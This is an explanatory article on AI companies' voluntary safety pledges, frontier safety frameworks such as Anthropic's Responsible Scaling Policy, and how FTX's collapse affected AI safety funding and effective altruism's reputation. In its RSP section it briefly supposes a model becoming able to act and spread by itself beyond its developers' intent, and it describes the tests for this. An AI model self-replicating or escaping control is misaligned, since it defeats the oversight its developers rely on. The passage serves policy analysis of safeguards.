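# AI developers' safety commitments and the question of trust after FTX

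## What AI developers have promised

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, have made public promises about safety to governments, to the public and in their own policies. People often conflate these promises with the story of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a prominent donor to work on the dangers of AI. FTX failed in November 2022. The first pledges that a government brokered with AI companies came eight months later, in July 2023, so FTX cannot have broken anyone's trust in them.

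AI safety's donors drew suspicion because of where their money came from and what they believed, and FTX became the best-known case. AI developers draw suspicion because they earn money by building and selling AI, and would have to give some of it up to keep a promise to hold a product back. That concern would make sense even if FTX had never existed. Critics later connected the two suspicions when they began to treat the donors, the researchers they paid and the companies as one network.

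Much of the early money for AI safety came from donors in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how money and careers can do the most good. Reducing risk from AI is one of its main causes. Many effective altruists also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. They usually argue that far more people may live in the future than are alive today, so even slightly reducing the chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe, which advanced AI might cause, would do a great deal of good. Some people accept only one of these views, and many who worry about AI accept neither.

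A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to. "Safety gesture" is a broader term for anything a developer says or does that outsiders may read as a sign of concern for safety, such as a pledge, a published policy, a delayed release, a grant to researchers or a call for regulation. Some of these gestures, such as delaying a release, don't involve a promise. Neither term implies that the company is sincere or insincere.

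### Pledges to governments

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In slightly shortened form, they promised to:

1. red-team their models (attack them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour), using both staff and outsiders, for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns such as biology and cyber;
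2. "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
3. invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model;
4. give outsiders an incentive to find and report vulnerabilities;
5. develop and deploy ways for users to tell that audio or visual content came from an AI, such as watermarks;
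6. report publicly on what their systems can and can't do, and on appropriate and inappropriate uses;
7. prioritise research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and privacy;
8. develop and deploy frontier AI systems that help with society's greatest challenges.

Some of the White House commitments are fairly easy to check, such as whether a company runs a bug bounty that covers its AI systems. Others leave a lot of room. The second requires only work in a certain direction, and the eighth is close to a promise to keep building the product. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to break the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators to score companies, because the commitments gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough. The average score was 53%.

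Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), described the pledges as a bridge to government action. Apple was the last to sign, on 26 July 2024. The White House reported its signature as one item in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), a progress report on President Biden's AI executive order.

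The scope of the commitments changed between the first and second rounds. In July, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then meant more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and their rivals. A company could therefore release a model as capable as the leader's existing one without these commitments covering it. In September, as Wang and colleagues point out, the White House replaced the industry frontier with the signing company's own most advanced model. This suits a firm like Salesforce better, since a rule limited to the industry frontier might never have applied to it.

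The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The commitments included no penalties and no way to monitor whether the companies kept them. Donald Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order, but this did not undo the commitments.

The July text also did not specify how the results of red-teaming would affect the decision to release a model, as Ee and O'Brien observed in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI. On a literal reading, a company could find that its model gave real help with bioweapons, publish the finding and release the model anyway, arguably without breaking any of the eight promises. Ee and O'Brien also noted that the text had no rule for deciding when to publish model weights deliberately, as Meta had done with some of its most advanced models.

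Later promises partly filled that gap. Six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) published outlines of their safety policies for Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. On 21 May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine had already signed commitments at the White House (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, xAI from the United States and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government added more organisations to the list on 7 February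 2025.

The signatories at Seoul reaffirmed all eight White House practices, in nearly the same words. Each company also made a new commitment to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In it the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it would keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk under the threshold. Sixteen companies on three continents had now made some form of pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model until stated safeguards are in place.

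The companies kept a good deal of discretion, though. Each sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and assesses whether its own remaining risk is low enough. It can withhold commercially sensitive information if disclosure would do more harm than good, and it can change its whole approach if it explains the change publicly. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but added that regulation would obviously have to accompany a voluntary commitment.

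### How a frontier safety framework works

Each Seoul signatory agreed to publish a frontier safety framework, a written policy that names dangerous capabilities, the tests for them, and the safeguards required if a model has them. The template was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), whose first version took effect on 19 September 2023, before the Seoul commitments (Anthropic, 2023). When it announced the policy, Anthropic credited the underlying idea to ARC Evals, a nonprofit, now called METR, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

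Anthropic limited the policy to catastrophic risks, meaning events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model. It saw two ways such an event could happen. Someone might misuse a model, for instance to build a biological weapon, or a model might become able to act and spread by itself in ways its developers never intended.

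Anthropic set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. It arranged these in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable for this to matter much. A model would count as ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded on half of a list of tasks that tested for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic counted anything the model could do after extra training costing up to 1% of the original training cost, because a thief who stole the weights could afford that much.

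Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted upwards for better training methods), and also every three months. To give early warning, it intended the tests to have a buffer, so that a model would trigger them at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. For example, if the trigger point is an effective compute of 1 and danger begins at 6, a model that narrowly avoids triggering the test at 0.99 will be tested again at about 4, before it becomes dangerous. This works only if the buffer is that wide, and Anthropic said it had aimed for this but did not claim to have achieved it. It also acknowledged that nobody could put a true upper bound on what a model can do.

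Anthropic promised that before training an ASL-3 model, it would make its security strong enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to be able to steal the weights, and that even a state could do so only at significant expense. Before releasing such a model, it would have world-class experts spend at least many dozens of hours per topic trying to get the model to help cause a catastrophe, and it would release the model only if they failed. It would also use automated systems to detect misuse and keep records of use for at least 30 days.

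If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop. It promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures. A tripped test led to one of several outcomes:

- With the safeguards already in place, Anthropic would switch them on and carry on training.
- Without them, it would pause and study the model. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until the safeguards existed.
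- If the model had already gone past the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.
- If the study showed that the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a new test, update the policy and resume.

Sceptics will look first at the last of these. There may be good reasons to decide that a test was too sensitive, but the company making that decision is the one that wants to resume training. Two other provisions loosened the promise. Anthropic left part of the commitment unwritten by promising to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. It also reserved the right to relax the restrictions, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe.

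Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the company's 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

The table shows who holds each power in the original version and the July 2026 version. The Responsible Scaling Officer is an Anthropic employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The right-hand column comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

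| Power | RSP version 1.0 (September 2023) | RSP version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the policy | Anthropic, with advice from ARC Evals | Anthropic |
| Testing the models | Anthropic; outside experts help to design some tests | Anthropic, with outside parties "as appropriate" |
| Judging the results | Anthropic; its chief executive and security chief meet if a model overshoots | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead leans heavily on the risks that competitors' systems pose anyway |
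| Checking compliance | The Responsible Scaling Officer, who reports to the board and the Trust each quarter | Internal reviews, plus a third-party review of procedure about once a year |
| Amending the policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | The board, in consultation with the Trust |

In the 2023 column, nobody outside Anthropic makes any of the decisions. ARC Evals advised, and the Trust had a right to be consulted and to see results, but it could not veto changes. By 2026 outsiders had a larger role. For example, the Trust can demand an external review of Anthropic's risk assessments and must approve the reviewers. But two Anthropic employees still make the final judgement about an ordinary model.

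Other developers adopted the same design. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the three companies' documents and found the same main elements in each, including conditions for halting development if safeguards fall short. All three companies kept the right to update their policies as they learned more.

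### Promises about structure and resources

A framework governs decisions about particular models. Some developers have also made promises about who gets to decide, and these promises predate the pledges to governments.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before it did, and to help that project instead. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital. It capped what investors could earn and kept the subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, so that a board with a duty to humanity could overrule commercial interests. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the corporation's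 directors.

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from early on, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust serves a role comparable to nonprofit control. Anthropic gave the trustees a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the board's directors and, over time, a majority. The Trust therefore influences safety decisions mostly through the board, since its direct powers under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are narrower.

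Promises about a company's structure are harder to drop quietly than policies, because changing the structure usually involves lawyers, shareholders and sometimes a state attorney general. They also guarantee less, because a board with full power to stop a release may choose not to use it.

Developers have also promised resources. OpenAI made the most specific pledge in July 2023, committing 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Most other promises give no amount. The White House signatories promised to "invest" in security and "prioritize" research on societal risks, and the Seoul signatories promised "sufficient resources" for their internal governance. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. This bears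 on the credibility of its other commitments, because a promise to pause means little if the company would go bankrupt during the pause.

### What is in force in late 2026

Anthropic works under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 8 July 2026 and is the ninth version since 2023. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced the original pause commitment with a promise to delay that depends largely on what competitors do. The current policy relies more on regular public Risk Reports and on a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic calls public targets and not hard commitments. On 19 October, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had met one of these goals, on finding weaknesses in its own safeguards, before the January 2027 deadline.

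OpenAI's position is less settled. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, appears to be the latest full text. Under its two thresholds, a model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the document as its models approached or crossed those thresholds, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass at each step from research to use by employees to public release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, so here too the reviewers belong to the organisation.

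These commitments are also less clearly voluntary than they were in 2023. California and the European Union now expect the largest developers to publish documents of this sort, and on 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match those rules. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has a compliance framework separate from its RSP. Publishing a framework is no longer voluntary where the law requires it, but any promises beyond the legal minimum remain voluntary.

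AI developers continue to make new promises, including an accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. That November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation and described what Anthropic had already done voluntarily towards them (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

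## What the FTX collapse did to AI safety's money and reputation

FTX put most of its AI money into shares of Anthropic and a much smaller amount into grants for researchers and charities. The grants stopped in November 2022, and some recipients worried that they might have to return money they had already received. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the Anthropic shares to help repay creditors before the shares became much more valuable.

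The damage to reputation is harder to measure. Most of the evidence concerns trust in effective altruism, which Bankman-Fried had publicly promoted, and is a poor guide to what people think of AI safety research or of the companies that build AI.

### The Future Fund and the $530 million

Bankman-Fried often told journalists that he had gone into finance because of "earning to give", the idea, which effective altruists had promoted, that people can do a lot of good by taking highly paid jobs and donating much of the money. He pledged to give away his whole fortune over time. Estimates at one point put it at more than $22 billion (Kahn, *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, 2022).

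He and his colleagues gave money through several organizations. The most important for AI safety was the FTX Future Fund, which the FTX Foundation launched in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In its launch announcement, the fund said it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. Safe AI was one of its areas of interest, and it was particularly keen on projects that could grow very large. Its team was tiny for such a budget. The *Future Fund* entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, lists five people: Nick Beckstead (who ran the FTX Foundation), Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill (an Oxford philosopher who had co-founded the movement).

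By 1 September 2022 the fund had awarded $160 million by its own count, though the EA Forum entry gives a total of around $100 million for the fund's whole life. Much of this had nothing to do with AI. Kahn lists $10 million for HelixNano, a startup working on a universal COVID-19 vaccine; $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement; and $15 million for Longview, which listed MacAskill and Beckstead as advisers. The fund also offered $7.5 million to Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, but that organisation's director told Kahn that the trustees had turned the money down after due diligence and other checks.

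Most of the money usually quoted for FTX's role in AI went to Anthropic. In December 2022, The New York Times' *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I* reported more than $530 million in grants and investments to more than 70 AI-related organisations, and described it as money spent to battle the dangers of AI. About $500 million of that bought the stake in Anthropic, which leaves roughly $30 million for everyone else, or about $400,000 each on average. The $530 million and $500 million figures are rounded, so the remainder could be off by several million, but it is clearly a small part of the total.

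Whether FTX's investment in Anthropic counts as spending on safety depends on one's view of Anthropic. Its founders had left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely, and a donor who shared their doubts could see the investment as helping a more careful company reach the frontier. But FTX was also buying shares in a business that builds AI, and could hope to profit from them. Fortune (2022) made a similar distinction in the week of the collapse, describing Bankman-Fried as a major donor both to projects trying to create extremely powerful AI and to projects trying to make it safe.

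The collapse took away money already given to or promised for AI safety research, probably tens of millions of dollars, and a much larger amount that people had come to expect. A fund that could in principle spend $1 billion a year had told researchers to think of projects on that scale, and it disappeared nine months later.

### Unpaid grants and clawbacks

The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022 (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that funded them. They expected the fund would be unable to honour many grants it had committed to.

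Donors like these often pay grants in instalments, so a grant announced months earlier could still fail. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, had won $5 million from Building a Stronger Future, Bankman-Fried's family foundation, for reporting on pandemics and bioterrorism. It received the first instalment in February 2022. The rest was due in April 2023 and April 2024, but the foundation put those payments on hold, Kahn reported. ProPublica said it would pay for the work from other sources. A small AI safety group, or a researcher who had left a job because of a grant, would often have had no other funding.

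Grantees who had already been paid could face a clawback, in which a bankruptcy estate recovers money that the company paid out before it went bankrupt. American federal law generally lets an estate challenge certain transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy, for instance if the company was insolvent at the time and got little of value in return. A supplier who delivered goods has a good defence against this, but a charity that received a gift has a weaker one, even if it did nothing wrong and knew nothing of any fraud. The Future Fund existed for only nine months, so every grant it paid fell within the two-year period.

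While Bankman-Fried was on trial in 2023, FTX's estate was looking into $6.5 million that the company had given to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, according to Nover in *Hard Numbers*. Some organisations did not wait for a demand. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where the model-testing group METR began, said it would return a $1.25 million grant. The possibility of a claim gave careful recipients a reason to leave grants unspent, even if no claim ever came.

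The crisis also started an argument about whose money to take. In the comments under Beckstead and colleagues' statement, a commenter from Lightcone, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, said they had thought Bankman-Fried dishonest before the collapse. Another reader asked why, in that case, Lightcone had accepted a Future Fund grant. The commenter answered that it is acceptable to take money from people of bad character if they give it openly and willingly, and often better than taking it from people one admires, because the admirable donors then have more to spend elsewhere. A third reader suggested that recipients state their reservations publicly when they accept a grant, so that accepting it doesn't look like an endorsement. Neither policy addresses the problem at FTX, which was that the money wasn't the donor's to give.

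### The Anthropic stake

FTX and Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, paid about $500 million in 2021 and 2022 for shares that at first amounted to about 13.6% of Anthropic. Anthropic issued new shares to later investors, which reduced the stake to about 7.8% by early 2024, according to *FTX продала акції Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian financial news site Minfin.

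In February 2024, the bankruptcy court allowed the estate to sell its Anthropic shares. In March, the estate agreed to sell about 29.5 million of them for $884 million. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*, which drew on the court filing, names the largest buyer as ATIC Third International Investment Company, which is linked to the government of Abu Dhabi and agreed to pay nearly $500 million. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had once worked, took nearly $100 million of the shares, and funds managed by Fidelity took about $44 million. The estate sold its last 15 million or so shares in May and June for a little over $450 million. The sales totaled about $1.34 billion, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid.

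At the time this looked like a success. Then Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83 each, which valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, and they closed the first day at $97.17, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported. At the closing price, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.8 trillion including those it may still have to issue, for example to employees, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

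Minfin cites a calculation by the cryptocurrency news site Decrypt that FTX's old stake would have been worth about $43.3 billion at that close, about 32 times what the estate got for it. This figure assumes that each share from 2024 had become ten by the listing, since 44.5 million shares at $97.17 would be worth only a tenth as much. The estate could not have collected the full amount because of taxes, limits on when early shareholders may sell, and the fall in price that such a large sale would cause. Even so, the gap is very large, and the gain went to the buyers. Three days before the listing, Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, put their combined profit at about $35 billion.

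The estate deserves little blame for this, because its job was to repay creditors, and keeping shares in a private company for another two and a half years would have risked their money. Under the plan a court approved in October 2024, FTX's creditors were due between $14.7 billion and $16.5 billion in total, and FTX estimated that most customers would get at least 118% of the dollar value of their accounts in November 2022. Customers who had held Bitcoin did not get it back, so they missed any later rise in its price.

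The sale of FTX's stake in Anthropic matters more for trust than the price. FTX has owned no part of the company since mid-2024, and none of the stake's gain since then has gone to the causes Bankman-Fried said he wanted to support. The buyers were ordinary financial investors. FTX has had no financial influence over Anthropic for most of the time the company has been writing and revising its safety promises, though a critic can still point out that a fraudster's money helped it get started.

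### How effective altruists reacted

The best early evidence on trust comes from an annual survey of effective altruists run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The 2022 survey was already under way when FTX failed, and in December Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism added a section on the crisis. Rethink Priorities also sent a separate link to people who had already finished the main survey. In total, 1,312 people answered the new questions.

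Respondents rated their current satisfaction with the EA community on a ten-point scale and also rated, from memory, their satisfaction at the start of November. The average was 0.54 points lower after the collapse, a drop Rethink Priorities called significant but small. Some readers disagreed, because hardly anyone who is deeply unhappy with a movement keeps filling in its surveys, so in practice the scores fall only in the top part of the scale. Of the 951 people who gave both ratings, 43% lowered their score, 53% left it unchanged and 4% raised it. Two thirds of those who lowered their score did so by one point.

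Respondents lost more trust in EA's people than belief in its ideas. In the survey, 31% said they had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders, not counting anyone at FTX or Alameda, and 38% said they were now less likely to associate themselves with EA in public. More than half had new concerns about the organisations that run EA (58%) or about its community and norms (55%). Only 25% had new concerns about its principles or philosophy, and 66% said they had none. Large majorities still tended to trust each of three central organisations, though trust was lowest in the Centre for Effective Altruism.

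Some of the loss of trust in EA leaders concerned what they might have known about Bankman-Fried. In a comment on Beckstead and colleagues' statement, a former Alameda employee wrote that a group of staff had left the firm in 2018 after clashing with him, and that people had since raised concerns about him with EA leaders. The employee knew of those conversations only secondhand. The commenter from Lightcone said that almost everyone they had asked had told them to assume Bankman-Fried lied more than most people do, though nobody had expected large-scale fraud. Another commenter had asked around in 2021 and heard only that the early break-up at Alameda had been hard. People wrote these recollections within days or weeks of the collapse, and their accounts don't agree. But they help explain why a member could lose faith in EA's leaders while still believing in its philosophy.

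MacAskill publicly condemned Bankman-Fried and the reasoning that might excuse him. He wrote that anyone who had committed fraud had abandoned the movement's principles, and that effective altruists should firmly reject the idea that ends justify means. Kahn reports that he also wrote, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed." Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose foundation, Open Philanthropy, was also a major funder of the same causes, was harsher. He thought effective altruism had either encouraged the conduct or supplied a convenient excuse for it, and that both were bad.

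In the survey, people who gave higher priority to longtermist causes, among which Rethink Priorities counted AI risk, biosecurity and nuclear security, were less concerned on every question about concerns. Those who prioritised global poverty and mental health were more concerned. Longtermists also tended to trust the central organisations more. So within EA, the people closest to AI safety lost the least trust, even though the Future Fund had existed to support longtermist work. The survey doesn't show why. They may have known the people involved better and judged them more fairly, or they may have had more reason to be loyal.

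The researchers cautioned that respondents might not be representative. People upset by the crisis may have been especially keen to respond, which would make the results look too bad, or they may have left the movement, which would make the results look too good. The survey also mostly reaches people who are at least moderately involved. December 2022 was too early to capture the effect of the next few months, which brought more reports about what leaders had known and several scandals unrelated to FTX.

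The team asked again between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, with 398 respondents. Average satisfaction was 6.77, down from 6.99 a year earlier. Among the few people who could be matched across both surveys, it fell by 0.41 points, though with such a small group the true fall could have been anywhere from almost nothing to 0.86. However, respondents who looked back remembered being less satisfied just after the collapse than they were at the time of the survey. These results would be consistent if satisfaction kept falling into 2023 and then partly recovered.

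They might also just reflect bad memory. The matched respondents rated their satisfaction at 7.4 at the end of 2022, but a year later they remembered it as 6.9. That half-point error is about as large as the original drop of 0.54, which also relied on memory, though over weeks rather than a year. Satisfaction does seem to have fallen, because the scores people gave in the main survey also fell during those weeks, at every level of involvement, but the exact size of the drop is much less certain.

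By the winter of 2023–24, FTX was only one complaint among many. About three quarters of respondents gave reasons for being dissatisfied, and 13% of those called FTX a very important reason. By comparison, 22% said the same about how the movement ranks its causes, and 16% about too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. The clearest change was that 31% of people had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, whereas only 6% had permanently stopped promoting them. This is consistent with people coming to see the name as a liability while still believing in the work.

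### What they did

People's behaviour changed more than their survey answers did. Most of the figures that the movement's organisations publish on their own activity changed direction when FTX failed. Giving What We Can, in the table below, asks people to pledge a share of their income to effective charities, and EA Funds pools donations and distributes them as grants.

| Measure | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
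|---|---|---|
| New Giving What We Can pledges | The monthly rate in 2022 | About 70% lower in 2023 |
| EA Newsletter subscribers | A gain of about 289 a month from June 2020 | A loss of about 153 a month, December 2022 to August 2023 |
| Monthly donors to EA Funds | Growth on the year before in every month since 2017 | About 10% fewer than a year earlier at the start of 2023, 20% fewer by September |
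| Rise in EA Funds donors from November to December | 36% on average over five years | 6% in 2022 |
| Logged-in users of the EA Forum | 143% more in October 2022 than a year earlier | About the same in August 2023 as a year earlier |

Judging by these numbers, the collapse appears to have had more than a small effect. A half-point drop in satisfaction may be enough to make someone put off a lifetime pledge, and people who have never heard of the movement won't join it if its members have stopped using its name. In early 2022, only one of the 19 Google searches that people most often paired with "effective altruism" was clearly hostile. By summer 2023 there were eight, and half of those concerned FTX.

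But some of the fall probably has other causes. The movement had an unusually good 2022. MacAskill published a widely publicised book, *What We Owe the Future*, that August, and FTX was paying for a lot of outreach. If fewer people subscribe to a newsletter because nobody is paying to advertise it, the drop doesn't show a loss of trust. The comparison also depends heavily on the baseline year. Donations through EA Funds in the first nine months of 2023 were 23% below the same months of 2022 and 57% below 2021, but 6% above 2020.

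Attendance at the movement's main London conference rose in 2023, while it fell at the one in the San Francisco area. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and has steered many people towards work on AI risk, reported figures with no large effect from FTX. Those figures may be the most relevant to AI safety because they concern people deciding what to work on, whereas the pledges and the newsletter concern the whole movement, including its large programme on global poverty.

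### Students and the American public

Outside the movement, surveys found little reaction, mostly because few people had heard of effective altruism. Between November 2022 and February 2023, researchers asked American university students what they thought the term meant and where they had come across it. Of the 233 who had encountered it, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. Including indirect references raises the count to 18. In May 2023, organisers of university EA groups also reported very little concern about FTX on their campuses.

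The wording probably missed some of the damage. Someone might define effective altruism correctly, remember hearing of it from a friend, and still think worse of it because of FTX. Asking people about their doubts would have been a better test, as would surveying them after October 2023, when Bankman-Fried's trial put the story back in the news.

A survey of the American public in February and March 2023 had similar results. Around 99% of those who knew of EA did not mention FTX, and their attitudes to the movement were still positive on the whole. Those who knew of both EA and FTX thought considerably less of EA, but they were so few that the size of the difference is very uncertain.

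In the largest of these studies, Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 for the second wave of its Pulse project. It weighted the answers to match the population by age, sex, income, race, education, state and party. When shown a list of terms, 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% said the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. The researchers therefore also asked people to explain effective altruism in their own words. By that test, only 1–2% of adults knew what it was. More people had heard of FTX (16%) and Bankman-Fried (20%), though both figures were slightly lower than in the previous wave, in mid-2024. The figure for OpenAI was 62% and rising.

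Among the few who knew what EA was, 65% to 70% viewed it positively and 20% to 28% negatively. Those who had also heard of FTX rated EA about a point lower than those who hadn't (4.4 against 5.6 on the stricter test of awareness). This is consistent with the scandal having hurt the movement among people who could connect the two, but it doesn't prove it. Only around 56 to 112 people, or 1% to 2% of the sample, knew what EA was, and those who follow the news closely enough to know about FTX have probably met other criticisms of EA.

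The researchers also gave a short description of effective altruism to people who had not heard of it. About 57% responded positively and 7% negatively. This shows that the ideas are not unpopular in themselves, but the description didn't mention Bankman-Fried or FTX, so the result can't show how people would react after learning the history.

These results are easy to reconcile with the loss of trust inside the movement, because people can only lose trust in something they know about. Most Americans who followed the story saw FTX as a cryptocurrency exchange that had cheated its customers, and they paid little or no attention to its founder's views on philanthropy. Effective altruists knew the leaders who had praised him, and some had accepted his grants or planned careers around his money. They also argued for months on their discussion site about who had known what.

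The surveys largely miss people who know what effective altruism (EA) is but don't belong to it. Machine-learning researchers, technology workers, journalists and government officials are more likely than the average adult to have heard of both EA and FTX. They also decide whether to hire AI safety researchers, cite them or act on their advice. In 2023, a commenter on an EA Forum summary of the early results asked about this gap and guessed that the Bay Area technology scene, machine-learning researchers and academics could view EA more negatively than either members or the public do. The lower ratings from people who knew of FTX are weak evidence for that guess.

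### From effective altruism to AI safety

These figures are only indirect evidence about AI safety. The 2022 survey measured trust in EA, its leaders and three of its organisations. A respondent could lose faith in all of them and still think a given paper on controlling AI systems was correct. The survey also did not measure whether people trusted Anthropic, OpenAI or Google to keep a promise, and there is no reason to expect a fall in trust in a charity's leadership to carry over to companies with their own staff, customers and reasons for suspicion.

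Comparing interest in AI safety before and after FTX wouldn't isolate the scandal's effect either, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after the bankruptcy. Within months, AI's abilities and dangers had become a subject of ordinary conversation, and governments that had paid little attention began to hold meetings about them. If interest in AI safety rose in 2023, it might have risen even more without the scandal. An AI safety organisation that cut ties with effective altruism that year may have wanted to distance itself from FTX, or may have found a much wider audience. The figures on effective altruism have the same problem, since ChatGPT could have drawn people towards a movement that had worried about AI for years, and so hidden some of the damage.

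The funding figures also lack a good baseline. FTX gave on a large scale for less than a year, and its grants inflated the 2022 totals, which are the natural point of comparison. A fall in 2023 could simply mean that funding had returned to its earlier path. The size of the donors' fortunes gives some idea of what funders had expected. In November 2022 Kahn put Moskovitz's fortune at $6.8 billion, and Moskovitz had also pledged to give most of it away. Bankman-Fried's fortune, which turned out not to exist, had at one point been put at more than $22 billion, about three quarters of the two men's combined wealth.

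Small donors could not fill a gap of that size. The Long-Term Future Fund, which is part of EA Funds and supports a lot of AI safety research, raised about $2.2 million in the first nine months of 2023, 40% of it in September. The Future Fund had planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year across all its causes. After 2022, AI safety researchers who wanted philanthropic money depended more heavily on the few large donors who remained, especially Moskovitz. This may have been the most lasting financial effect of the collapse, because a field with only one major funder cannot easily carry on without it and so has to care a great deal about what that funder thinks.

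### The movement's own account in late 2026

In November 2026 Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that after several difficult years for effective altruism, "We're on an up right now" (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). He pointed to attendance at a conference in New York that October. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, said that the movement was now large enough to really influence the world.

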